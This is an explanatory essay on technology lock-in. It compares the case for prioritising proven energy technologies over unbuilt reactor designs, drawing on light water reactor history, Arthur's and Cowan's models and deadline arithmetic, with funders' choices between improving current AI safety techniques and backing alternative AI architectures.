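# Existing or unproven? Technology lock-in and the "prioritise existing technologies" argument, from nuclear reactors to AI paradigms

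## The energy argument and the AI choice it is compared with

Technology lock-in, an idea from economics, is a state in which an early lead keeps a technology dominant even if a rival would have been better with equal development. A common piece of advice in energy policy is to put money and time into low-carbon technologies that can already be built rather than wait for unproven reactor designs. Critics answer that a government that backs only what is ready may lock in whatever happened to be ready first. Funders of research on safe artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. They can fund improvements to the safety methods that developers already apply to today's models, or they can fund a different kind of AI that might be safer from the start.

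### Two public choices

The Scottish Government's policy statement *Nuclear energy* opposes new nuclear stations and calls renewables, storage, hydrogen and carbon capture the best route to net zero emissions by 2045. It adds that small modular reactors, whose main parts can be made in a factory, have not yet been shown to be competitive. Gillian Martin, then acting energy secretary, told BBC News that investment was "much better placed" in renewables (*Scotland to prioritise renewable energy over nuclear power*, 2025).

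The UK government is paying for the reactors. In April 2026 its nuclear company signed a contract with Rolls-Royce SMR for three units of a design that nobody has yet built, according to the government's *Great British Energy – Nuclear and Rolls-Royce SMR sign contract*. The Treasury had set aside £2.6 billion for the contract and the wider programme. The final investment decision should come in 2029 and power from the mid-2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *UK selects Wylfa to host at least three Rolls-Royce SMRs*.

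The nearest AI counterpart is also a British case. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million into a programme to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA justified the spending by arguing that current techniques have serious limitations and that very little research had gone into such guarantees. The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that would work with ARIA's mathematical checking tools, but ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that mainstream models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA kept the checking tools and, according to the current version of *Safeguarded AI*, applies them mainly to cybersecurity.

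Other public money supports both options. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than £27 million for some 60 projects on alignment, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend. In Germany, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND (2026), is offering €125 million for new model architectures and training methods, and excludes incremental improvements to existing ones. SPRIND wants European laboratories that can compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Safety is not its stated aim, so the programme is evidence about lock-in but provides little evidence about whether a new architecture would be safer.

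### What counts as existing

A reactor line is a family of reactors that share a coolant, which carries the heat away, and a moderator, which slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. Light water reactors use ordinary water for both, while fast reactors have no moderator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts units by type in *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) and *Permanent Shutdown Reactors*.

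| Reactor line | Operating | Under construction | Permanently shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water (pressurised and boiling) | 353 | 57 | 125 |
| Pressurised heavy water | 46 | 1 | 12 |
| Gas-cooled, graphite-moderated | 8 | 0 | 44 |
| Water-cooled, graphite-moderated | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| High-temperature gas | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Light-water reactors make up 85% of the operating nuclear fleet and 92% of the units under construction, and merit only partly explains their dominance. The designs that promoters now call "advanced" are mostly sodium-cooled fast reactors, high-temperature gas reactors and molten salt reactors, whose fuel is dissolved in liquid salt. All three are rare, but fast and high-temperature gas reactors are not new. Owners have shut down twelve of them, and three operate today.

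"Unproven" can therefore mean two things. The Rolls-Royce reactor has not been built, but it is a small pressurised water reactor, and that type is the most widely deployed in the world. So the UK government can call small modular reactors "proven technology" while the SNP, Scotland's governing party, calls the nuclear projects London favours "experimental". A molten salt reactor is unproven in a stronger sense, because there is no fleet of similar reactors to learn from.

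"Commercially viable" is also ambiguous. For a reactor, it means roughly that a regulator will license it and that utilities will order it at a price they can recover from customers. In *Not So Advanced*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, adds the condition that developers must first demonstrate that a design is safe, sustainable and resistant to weapons proliferation. On a strict reading, even light water reactors, the dominant type, struggle to qualify in Britain, where the government is putting £14.2 billion into Sizewell C, a large light water station. An AI system is commercially viable when people pay to use it instead of the leading models, which depends on its usefulness and price. Unlike a reactor, which has to satisfy a safety regulator before it sells any electricity, an AI model can win millions of customers without anyone having shown that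 it is safe.

Three terms describe the AI side:

- An **AI paradigm** is a basic way of building AI systems. The current one trains large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, with a great deal of data and computation. ChatGPT is an example.
- **Production safety techniques** are methods that developers already apply to released models. In training on human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. Filters and pre-release tests also belong here.
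- An **alternative architecture** is a design that departs from the current paradigm and has no commercially competitive product. One example is a system that never stops learning and revises its picture of the world with every interaction. SPRIND (2026) chose teams working on this among the ten it began funding in July.

The line between a new AI paradigm and a new design within the existing one is blurry. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* lists state-space models among the designs SPRIND had in mind. These models process text by keeping a running summary of what came before, but developers still train them as large networks on large amounts of data, so they resemble a new light water design more than a new reactor line.

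### The argument in five premises

The case for existing energy technologies has a broad and a narrow version. The SNP takes the broad one, opposing all new nuclear stations, including large ones of a familiar type. The narrow version applies only to unproven reactors, and it is the one that might also apply to AI. Around the start of 2023, Stephanie Cooke, a former editor of *Nuclear Intelligence Weekly*, made the narrow case in Energy Intelligence's *'Advanced' Nuclear Reactors*, urging legislators to "focus on proven technologies". The argument has the following steps.

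1. **Resources are limited and shared.** Austria's climate ministry states this outright in BMK's *New Nuclear Power and the Climate Emergency*: a euro spent on a new nuclear plant is a euro less for other climate action.
2. **There is a deadline.** Scotland's is 2045. Cooke quotes the Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson, who holds that a technology needing ten years between planning and operation is no solution at all.
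3. **Existing options work well enough and improve with use.** The Austrian ministry puts the building time of a solar or wind farm at a few months, or two years at most for a large one. "Well enough" has to cover windless days too, which is why the Scottish plan includes storage.
4. **Unproven options will arrive late and cost more than promised.** NuScale, an American developer, told its regulator in 2008 that it would apply for design certification in 2010, and Cooke reports that its plans slipped by more than a decade. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Small modular reactors* (2026) finds most such designs unlikely to deliver electricity at scale before 2050. A Scottish minister agreed with campaigners, according to NFLA's *Holyrood Minister says there will be no Advanced Modular Reactors in Scotland*, that advanced reactors would be expensive and would probably miss the 2045 target.
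5. **Supporting them therefore delays the goal.**

The last step needs all the others, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose a pound spent on wind avoids *a* tonnes of carbon dioxide before the deadline. A pound spent on a new reactor avoids *b* tonnes before the deadline if the reactor is on time, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. Let *k* be the share of the reactor pound that would have gone to wind if the reactor had not received it. Spending the pound on the reactor then changes the total avoided by

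*pb* − *ka*

and the argument succeeds when *ka* is larger than *pb*.

Most of the public debate is about *p* and *b*, or how late and how expensive reactors are. But if *k* is zero, a reactor cannot delay anything, however badly the project goes. In Scotland *k* may well be small. Scottish ministers can refuse consent for a nuclear station, but the UK government controls the nuclear budget, and refusing consent does not move that money to Scottish wind farms. The Scottish Government even cut its own capital budget for offshore wind in January 2026, as Baker reports in *SNP condemns 'nuclear obsession' after UK government says Scotland has 'high potential'*.

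The choice of deadline matters nearly as much. A Rolls-Royce reactor that starts up in 2035 avoids no emissions before 2030, but by 2045 it will have generated power for ten years.

### The lock-in argument in the same form

1. **Technologies improve with use.** Economists call this increasing returns: each sale makes the product better or cheaper for the next buyer, through experience, larger factories and a trained workforce.
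2. **An early lead can come from something other than merit,** such as one large customer or plain luck in timing.
3. **A rival that nobody uses does not improve.** Any comparison made today therefore flatters the leader, because it sets a mature product against an immature one.
4. **Switching gets harder over time.** Suppliers, regulators and university courses all adapt to the leader, and no single buyer will pay to rebuild them around something else.
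5. **Backing whatever is ready can therefore entrench an inferior technology.** Some money for rivals buys option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Both arguments rely on the fact that technologies improve with use. That improvement is a reason to buy more wind turbines, but it could also shut out something better. The disagreement is over how good the neglected rival would have become and whether there is time to find out, neither of which is easy to observe. Even the textbook example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, remains in dispute because nobody has settled whether a different layout would be faster.

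### Carrying the argument over to AI

Applied to AI, the five premises would be that researchers, computing power and grants are limited; that dangerously capable systems may arrive soon; that the safety techniques now in production work tolerably; that these techniques improve with each release; and that alternative architectures will arrive late, if at all. The conclusion would be that funding those alternatives delays safe AI.

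Parts of this argument have advocates. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that releasing gradually more capable models, while strengthening safeguards, reveals problems early and shows what works in practice. ARIA cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised systems, before choosing one, because it expected mainstream models to reach the same goal first. The premise that existing methods work well enough looks weaker. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers have better ways to train safer models and monitor their outputs, but warns that it is often uncertain how well these measures prevent harm.

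The lock-in argument also has supporters. Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's challenges, says that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind, and that the next paradigm is still an open question. In the same statement where it defends gradual release, OpenAI says it wants funders to support research that would matter even if "today's dominant methods" fail to scale as expected.

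Applying the energy argument to AI is an inference, and so is every step from reactors to AI in this and later sections without a named source. Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they ask other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The choice between a mature technology and an immature rival is not one of these areas.

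The comparison also has a central flaw, which is that a safety technique cannot replace an architecture in the way a solar farm can replace a reactor. The solar farm and the reactor both feed electricity into a grid, whereas a safety technique is something a developer applies to an architecture. Training on human feedback, for example, changes the behaviour of an AI system that already exists. The choice is therefore between today's neural networks, with the safety techniques developed around them, and some other architecture, with whatever techniques it turns out to need.

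A closer parallel is a government's choice between paying for better safety systems on light water reactors and paying for another type of reactor that promoters call inherently safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared light water reactors with the main alternatives. According to NRDC's summary, the new designs offered no obvious improvement large enough to justify their risks, and each raised new safety issues that would take substantial analysis and testing to resolve.

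A new AI architecture could cause the same problem. Developers can learn a lot from pre-release tests of a model that stays fixed after release, but much less if the model keeps learning from its users. Filters that scan a system's output should be easier to reuse, because they do not depend on how the system produced it. Some of the training methods on SPRIND's list would completely replace training on human feedback, and developers' experience with it might then be of little use.

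The two kinds of spending also compete less directly than wind and nuclear do, because techniques developed for one AI architecture can be used with another. ARIA's tools for proving that software is correct were meant for specialised systems, but they are now used on code written by mainstream models.

The two cases also differ in whether investment affects the deadline. Building solar farms does not bring 2045 closer, but progress within the current AI paradigm determines when safety methods have to work. Dalrymple found that every frontier model of the preceding year had exceeded expectations. Funding work to make today's models more dependable also makes them more useful, so it may shorten the time available even when the funder's only aim is safety.

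## How an early lead locked in the light water reactor

The lock-in argument owes much to a model that the economist W. Brian Arthur wrote up in 1983. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan applied it to nuclear history and argued that light water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. Cowan's account of the history is harder to judge than Arthur's model, which is easy to check by hand.

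### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and must each choose technology A or technology B. Nobody can wait. Half the buyers are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so past sales raise the payoff. With some simple numbers, the payoffs look like this:

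| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + past adoptions of A | 8 + past adoptions of B |
| Type S | 8 + past adoptions of A | 10 + past adoptions of B |

If the first buyer is an R, A is worth 10 to that buyer and B is worth 8, so R chooses A. If an S comes next, B is worth 10 and A is worth 9, so S chooses B, and each technology has one buyer. Both survive as long as the two types of buyer arrive in a reasonably even mix.

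Suppose the first three buyers happen to be S, so B has three adoptions and A has none. The next R buys B, which is now worth 11 to it, against 10 for A. Every later buyer does the same, and each sale widens the gap. Once either technology leads by more than two adoptions, every later buyer chooses it. With these numbers that takes nine sales on average, and A and B are equally likely to win the market. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

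A and B have been equally good overall so far, so neither one winning is a bad outcome. Now suppose type S's payoff from A starts at 4 instead of 8, still rising by one point with each past adoption of A. B is then better for the population as a whole, by an average of 2 points per buyer. Type S also holds out longer, switching to A only when A leads by more than 6 adoptions. A still takes the whole market three times in ten.

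A technology with less potential can lock in even without bad luck. Arthur also considered identical buyers and technologies that improve at different speeds. Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each sale, while B starts at 8 and would gain 2. The first buyer takes A, which makes A better still for the second buyer. Each buyer is right to choose A, so nobody ever buys B. After three sales each, however, B would be at 14 and A at 13.

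The timing of a subsidy also matters in the model, because B needs a larger one as A's lead grows. In the original table, a subsidy of 3 to B at the start would make every buyer choose B. Once A leads by 20, winning over a type S buyer takes a subsidy of more than 18, and winning over a type R buyer takes more than 22. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep both technologies alive has little room for error, since small subsidies do nothing and large ones may drive out the leader instead.

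Four leading journals turned the paper down over six years, as Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. Its model has two limits that matter for energy. If the gains from use run out, both technologies can survive. Similarly, Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market because they eventually run into rising costs, as hydropower does when the good dam sites are gone. So the model fits a contest between reactor designs better than one between reactors and wind farms. Arthur also assumed that no company owned either technology or could cut its price to win customers, but reactor manufacturers did cut prices to win customers.

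### How a careful planner can drop the better technology

Even a far-sighted government that could pay for experiments might not avoid the trap that catches Arthur's buyers, who think only of themselves. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, showed this with a second model, the multi-armed bandit, which is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player learns about an arm only by pulling it, so testing other arms means giving up pulls on the one that looks best so far.

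Suppose everyone knows that 60% of plants of an established type succeed. A new type is equally likely to be a good design, with an 80% success rate, or a poor one, with a 20% success rate. A planner builds one plant a year and values a success next year at 90% of a success this year.

The new type is worth trying, even though its expected success rate is only 50%, because a success would raise the chance that it is the good design to 80%. But a failure would lower that chance to 20% and the expected success rate to 32%, so the planner would do best to go back to the established type. Building more plants of that type provides no information about the new one, so the planner would never return to it.

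Even if the new design is the good one, the planner has a one in four chance of abandoning it for ever, because that is how often its failures will at some point outnumber its successes. This strategy is optimal, and a less patient planner would do no better. The same arithmetic would apply to a funder that tries an alternative AI architecture once, gets a poor result and abandons it.

Engineers knew the danger from experience. Cowan quotes the British engineer Christopher Hinton, who reminded a United Nations conference on atomic energy that the explosion of one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam engines had set back steam power by many years.

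### A reactor for submarines

After the war, no reactor design was the obvious choice. Cowan reports that in 1955 engineers could list about 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical, and that about 12 were still under serious consideration in 1958.

By then the US Navy had chosen a reactor design for its submarines. In 1946 it had assigned Captain Hyman Rickover to study reactors for submarines, which could stay submerged far longer if their engines did not need air. Alvin Weinberg, who later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and colleagues there suggested using ordinary water under pressure. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) gives two reasons: neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be small, and naval engineers already understood water systems. Rickover at first preferred liquid sodium, which promised higher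 efficiency and silent pumps. He ran both projects side by side, with Westinghouse working on water and General Electric on sodium.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In Cowan's account, the rush that followed favoured whichever reactor could be ready soonest. It helped end General Electric's plan to develop a sodium-cooled design into the first economic civilian power reactor. In April 1950 the government turned that work into a submarine project, partly because it was proving harder than expected and partly because of the military situation.

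The water-cooled prototype reached full power in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium prototype leaked because the sodium reacted badly with the particular steel in its superheaters, which heat the steam further. Rickover had insisted on building the prototype and the submarine at the same time, so the submarine *Seawolf* leaked too. It ran for tens of thousands of hours at reduced efficiency before the Navy replaced its reactor with a pressurised water one. This is close to the bandit model, because a fault in one component of the first two machines of their kind helped end the Navy's interest in a whole reactor line.

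### Shippingport and the case for what was ready

The first large civilian nuclear power station in the United States, Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When President Eisenhower's administration cut funding for the troubled carrier reactor, Rickover had a fallback plan to build much the same machine on land. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was in charge of both military and civilian reactors, wanted to do more research before building it, but Cowan notes that the AEC was overruled.

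Building Shippingport meant prioritising the technology that was ready, for reasons that resemble the modern case for building wind farms instead of new reactors. The Cold War created a deadline. Britain was about to open Calder Hall, a gas-cooled station that began supplying power in 1956, and the Soviet Union was planning 2,500 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960. The light water reactor had a working prototype and an experienced manufacturer, while most of the alternatives existed on paper or as small experiments.

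Ken Davis, the AEC's director of reactor development in 1955, turned this into a general policy. He argued that nuclear power would lose political support unless it became competitive soon, and that the only way to get there was to pick a single reactor line and improve it step by step. This account comes from Weinberg, who disagreed with Davis at the time. Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022) reproduces the passage, and Touran's separate notes on the same book record the same argument.

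Light water was "ready" only in the sense that the US Navy and its contractors happened to know it. Calder Hall was producing electricity with gas and graphite before Shippingport, the light water plant, started up. Shippingport also cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuelled plant. The AEC's five-year plan of 1954 funded light water alongside a sodium-cooled reactor, a liquid-fuelled reactor and a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses.

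The next plants went better. Ten New England utilities paid for the Yankee reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts. Westinghouse supplied it, and it cost at least 20% less than estimated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Context of Nuclear Regulation* attributes Westinghouse's position in the civilian market largely to its early submarine work.

### How the lead grew

American policy extended light water's lead to Europe. France hoped that Euratom, the new European atomic energy community, would spread its own gas graphite reactors across the continent. But the United States offered subsidies to European buyers, and Cowan points out that these covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. That helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. American utilities took it as a sign that light water was good when Europeans began to give up gas graphite,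 and Europeans drew the same conclusion as American utilities ordered more light water plants.

In the United States, the manufacturers gained their lead by fixing the price of a plant in advance and paying for any overrun themselves. General Electric announced one of these "turnkey" contracts in 1963, for a station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. The plant was expected to supply electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent), 60% below the figure the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Even Weinberg, who had wanted a different reactor, announced in 1964 that economic nuclear power had arrived.

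According to Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, General Electric and Westinghouse lost significant sums on 14 turnkey plants. But their low prices worked much as an early subsidy does in Arthur's model. Utilities rushed to order reactors, often without a fixed price, and had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale plants came online. In 1968 the largest light water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts. Cowan notes that the average reactor ordered that year had a capacity of 926 megawatts.

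Within a single firm, light water seems to have improved with use, as the model requires. Cowan cites evidence that capital costs fell by about 10% each time a firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm's eighth plant, three doublings after its first, would cost about 27% less, other things being equal. Another study that Cowan cites puts the saving at 12% after the first plant and a further 4% after the second.

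Across the American industry, however, real construction costs and building times rose throughout the period, which Gillespie and colleagues call a "reverse learning curve". Plants grew larger and more complex, and safety rules tightened. About half the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, which limited the experience each could gain. A builder on its eighth plant could charge less than a beginner in the same year and still charge more than anyone had paid five years before.

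This weakens the textbook account, in which the leading technology extends its lead because its costs keep falling. Much of light water's advantage after 1963 came from expectations. Buyers believed the next plant would be cheap, and they saw other buyers ordering the same type of reactor. Arthur allowed for this, suggesting that a belief about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling even when it has little evidence behind it.

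### Would another reactor have been cheaper?

A technology can become locked in without being worse than its rivals. Cowan's evidence that light water was worse includes two comparisons from the 1950s. In J. A. Lane's 1957 study of seven kinds of reactor, gas graphite cost far less than light water. Project Size-Up compared the types under both American and British conditions, and its UK case ranked them in the same order. But Cowan also cites a 1954 survey by Theodore Stern that reached the opposite conclusion.

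| Estimate (mills per kilowatt-hour) | Light water | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1954 | 6.4 boiling, 6.8 pressurised | 6.5 fast breeder, 10.3 sodium graphite |
| Lane, 1957 | 14.7 | 4.7 gas graphite |
| Project Size-Up, UK case | 13.1 | 8.0 gas graphite |

All of these cost estimates are unreliable. Light water costs twice as much in Lane's study as in Stern's from three years earlier. Cowan acknowledges that the estimates for water reactors assumed rather small plants, at a time when everyone expected larger ones to be cheaper. Stern thought that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

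Results from real plants are more informative, and in the United States they favour light water. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both the AEC's experiments and its demonstration plants. Heavy water, fast breeder, sodium graphite and organic-cooled designs all did worse, and after the second round of demonstrations the AEC concentrated on light water.

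That is a serious objection to Cowan, but not a decisive one. The navy had already spent years funding light water, so the trials compared a developed technology with several undeveloped ones. The AEC also narrowed the field before utilities could choose for themselves. And gas graphite, which Lane and Project Size-Up rated cheapest, is not among the failures that Gillespie and colleagues list. The government did start building a gas-cooled reactor near Oak Ridge, partly to find out why the British were interested in the design. According to Touran's notes, it was too expensive and only half finished by 1965, and the government cancelled it.

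Britain comes closest to a real test of lock-in because it chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American light water design in the 1960s. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that the choice has a reputation as one of the worst decisions by a British government. As early as 1972, Arthur Hawkins, who chaired the state electricity company, called it "an economic catastrophe we must not repeat".

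Yet the same reactors later ran well. *Why British nuclear flopped* credits more professional management, and Cowan observed that from the mid-1980s the reactors looked more reliable than other types. The British experience fits both the view that gas cooling was a poor choice and the view that people never get enough practice with a design that has only one national customer, so one country's programme isn't enough to decide between them.

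Heavy water reactors are a more plausible example of a missed opportunity. Cowan compared operating records up to 1987 and found that heavy water had outperformed light water. Averaging the results by country makes light water look better, because Belgium and Sweden had very good records with it, but heavy water still came out ahead. Heavy water reactors also survived commercially, so light water has not taken over the market as completely as Arthur's model would predict.

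### The safety argument that did not scale

Promoters of the light water reactor later claimed that it had been chosen for its safety. Weinberg, who was there, called this untrue. He wrote in his autobiography that the early designers "almost never compared the intrinsic safety" of light water with that of its competitors. They assumed that engineers could make any reactor safe by adding equipment, and never worked out how much equipment each type would need.

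For small reactors this was a reasonable view. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay. Weinberg explained the consequences in a 1973 text that Kearney (2015) reposted as *The Safety of Nuclear Power*. Immediately after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 7% of its full-power heat, and it melts if cooling fails. The early safeguard was a containment vessel, a strong sealed shell around the reactor. While reactors were small, engineers could prove by calculation that melted fuel would not generate enough heat to get through the vessel.

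The proof no longer worked above a certain size. A 1,000-megawatt power station produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its fuel still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, more than the electrical output of the Yankee plant. Nobody could establish whether the fuel would melt through the containment, so safety now depended on emergency cooling systems working every time.

Weinberg was not neutral, since he championed a rival, the molten salt reactor, and left Oak Ridge after clashing with the AEC over safety and reactor choice. The quotations from his autobiography also come from a website that promotes thorium reactors. But independent sources support him on this point. A task force that the AEC set up reported in 1967 that a severe core melt could breach the containment, and regulators then shifted their attention to preventing such accidents. According to a history from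 the Idaho National Laboratory, competition was pushing the two leading manufacturers towards 1,000-megawatt plants before anyone had tested how a large reactor would behave after losing its coolant.

The features that had suited light water reactors to submarines became disadvantages on land. Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984), in *The Second Nuclear Era*, traced much of the trouble to compactness, because a small, powerful core contains little material to absorb heat. If a 1,000-megawatt pressurised water reactor loses its cooling, the water temperature rises by about 30°C a minute even after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction. Back-up systems must therefore start within minutes, and they need their own pumps, power supplies and instruments. Large plants thus lost the simplicity that had originally made light water attractive. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling alone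 lasted 23 months and filled 22,000 pages.

Arthur had described this kind of lock-in as the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, but by the time those conditions change, too much has been built around it for anyone to switch.

None of this shows that light water reactors were more dangerous than their competitors. Weinberg and colleagues judged that every commercial type then available, including light water, heavy water and high-temperature gas reactors, met the regulator's proposed safety standard. They also estimated that changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had made a core melt in a light water reactor three to six times less likely. Their evidence supports the narrower criticism that keeping large light water reactors safe took more and more added equipment, and that no one had asked in advance whether another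 design would have needed less.

### Could anyone have known better?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argue that a choice should be judged by what people could have known and done at the time. If early events only determine which of two equally good options everyone uses, nothing is lost. If a choice looks wrong only in hindsight, it was bad luck that no policy could have avoided. Lock-in is a real failure only if people knew about a better option, could have taken it and still passed it up. They think such cases are rare because anyone who spots a better technology can make money by helping others switch to it, for instance by selling it at a loss at first.

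On cost, the adoption of light water looks more like bad luck than failure, and it may not have been even bad luck. Light water was among the cheapest options in Stern's 1954 figures, and Lane's figures came out only after work on Shippingport was well under way. Cowan concedes that light water's inferiority cannot be proved. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, and nobody can observe a history in which gas graphite received the Navy's money. The turnkey contracts are even an example of the mechanism that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, since two companies took losses to establish a technology they believed in, although that technology was already ahead.

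The AEC could have compared the designs' safety on paper by estimating how much protective engineering each would need at full size. Such a study would have cost very little next to a power station. Weinberg concluded that settling on one type of reactor before making that comparison had been premature.

The market was also unlikely to correct the omission. Much of the benefit of a safer reactor goes to the people who live near it, not to the utility that pays for it. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident, so utilities had little reason to buy a safer design if an entrepreneur offered one. Gillespie and colleagues stress that the value of this protection is highly uncertain, but the estimates put it at no less than the AEC's total spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

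Existing manufacturers had a further reason not to offer an inherently safe reactor, because advertising a new reactor as safer invites questions about the old ones. Weinberg and colleagues faced the same problem, and had to insist that recommending such a reactor did not mean they thought current ones were unsafe. Their preferred candidate was PIUS, a Swedish design for which they could find no sequence of events that would melt the core. They estimated that a 100-megawatt prototype would cost about $500 million, a third of 1% of the $150 billion that the American light water fleet was going to represent, but nobody built one.

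## The case for building what already works, and the record of new reactors

Climate policy sets deadlines, so slowness is an objection to a new reactor whatever its price. PIUS, the Swedish reactor that Weinberg and colleagues favoured, had no such deadline.

### The argument from delay

Haywood, Leroutier and Pietzcker (2023) made this objection in *Why investing in new nuclear plants is bad for the climate*. They argued that the European Union has to cut emissions from its electricity grid almost to zero in the 2030s, so governments should prefer the technology that is cheapest and quickest to deploy. In their view, renewables are both cheaper and quicker to deploy than new nuclear plants, so each euro spent on new nuclear instead of renewables delays decarbonisation. During that delay, old coal and gas plants keep running and emitting carbon dioxide.

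The argument is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns whether to build new plants in the United States and Europe, not whether to close old ones. It leaves out China, where the state sets electricity prices and subsidises capital, which makes it hard to compare the profitability of different power stations.

The argument also treats a technology's track record only as evidence of how quickly and cheaply it can be built. The large reactors that Europe has been building are light water reactors, an established technology, and Haywood and colleagues oppose them because they are slow to build and expensive. By the same test, a completely new device would deserve support if factories could produce it cheaply within two years.

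The last step also assumes that the euro would otherwise have gone to renewables. This assumption sets *k* to one in the algebra of the first section.

### Price and time

The British government guarantees many generators a fixed price per megawatt-hour, which allows a comparison of nuclear power and offshore wind. Hinkley Point C, a large light water station under construction in Somerset, will get £92.50 in 2012 money. Offshore wind farms that won contracts in the 2026 auction will get £91 in 2024 money. In 2024 US dollars, those prices are $164 for Hinkley and $116 for the wind farms, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Emerging insights* (2026), a set of workshop slides from an international coalition of companies and research groups. Hinkley and the wind farms should all start generating around 2030, although the government signed Hinkley's contract in 2016.

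Part of the gap comes from the cost of borrowing. The commission assumes that a builder spends money evenly over the construction period, so the average pound is spent half that time before the plant earns anything. If construction takes ten years and investors want 5% a year above inflation, financing adds about 28% to the cost of building. Hinkley's investors wanted roughly 8%, which would add 47%. Some governments in Europe and Asia fund reactors from their own balance sheets at about 1%, which would add 5%.

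Construction time has a similar effect. At 5%, a plant that takes five years to build bears an extra 13%, compared with 28% for one that takes ten. The Energy Transitions Commission assumes five years for most of the world and ten for the United States and Europe, and even ten can be optimistic. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years from first concrete to first electricity, in December 2024. The objections about cost and speed are therefore linked, because delay makes a plant more expensive even if nothing has to be rebuilt.

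### How the deadline decides

Suppose a government can spend the same money on either of two options. Option A, like a programme of wind farms, avoids 1 unit of emissions a year from year 2. Option B, like a new reactor, avoids 1.5 units a year from year 12.

| By the end of year | Total avoided by A | Total avoided by B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 38 | 42 |

A government with a deadline in year 20 should choose A, and one that cares about the total in year 40 should choose B. The two governments could agree on every fact about wind farms and reactors and still disagree about which to buy.

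The result is very sensitive to delays. Each year of delay to B postpones the break-even point by three years, because B loses 1.5 units and gains on A by only half a unit a year. If B starts in year 15, it does not catch up until year 41. Cost overruns matter even more. If B costs 50% more than planned, the same money buys only 1 unit a year, the same as A, so B stays ten units behind permanently.

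The example also assumes that a given amount of clean electricity always avoids the same amount of carbon dioxide, but it avoids less as the rest of the grid gets cleaner. If the benefit falls in a straight line to zero in year 30, when no fossil fuel plants are left to displace, A avoids about 13 units in total and B about 8, so B never catches up. Haywood and colleagues have this situation in mind when they warn about delay in a decarbonising world. But this scenario assumes that the grid will become clean without B, which defenders of nuclear power doubt.

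For AI safety the calculation would be harder, because nobody knows the deadline. If year 20 and year 40 are equally likely, A averages 28 units and B averages 27, a gap too small to decide between them. Safety also may not add up over time as carbon savings do. A tonne avoided in year 3 still counts in year 20, but a safety method has to work on the day someone deploys a dangerous system. If only the yearly rate at the deadline matters, B is ahead from year 12 rather than year 32.

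### Paper reactors and real reactors

The start date for B is a forecast, and forecasts for unbuilt reactors tend to be too optimistic. Rickover wrote the classic warning in June 1953, the year his water-cooled submarine prototype reached full power. His memo contrasts "academic" reactors with practical ones. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build. It needs very little development and is still in the study phase. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive. It is under construction and behind schedule, and its engineers spend enormous effort on apparently trivial problems such as corrosion.

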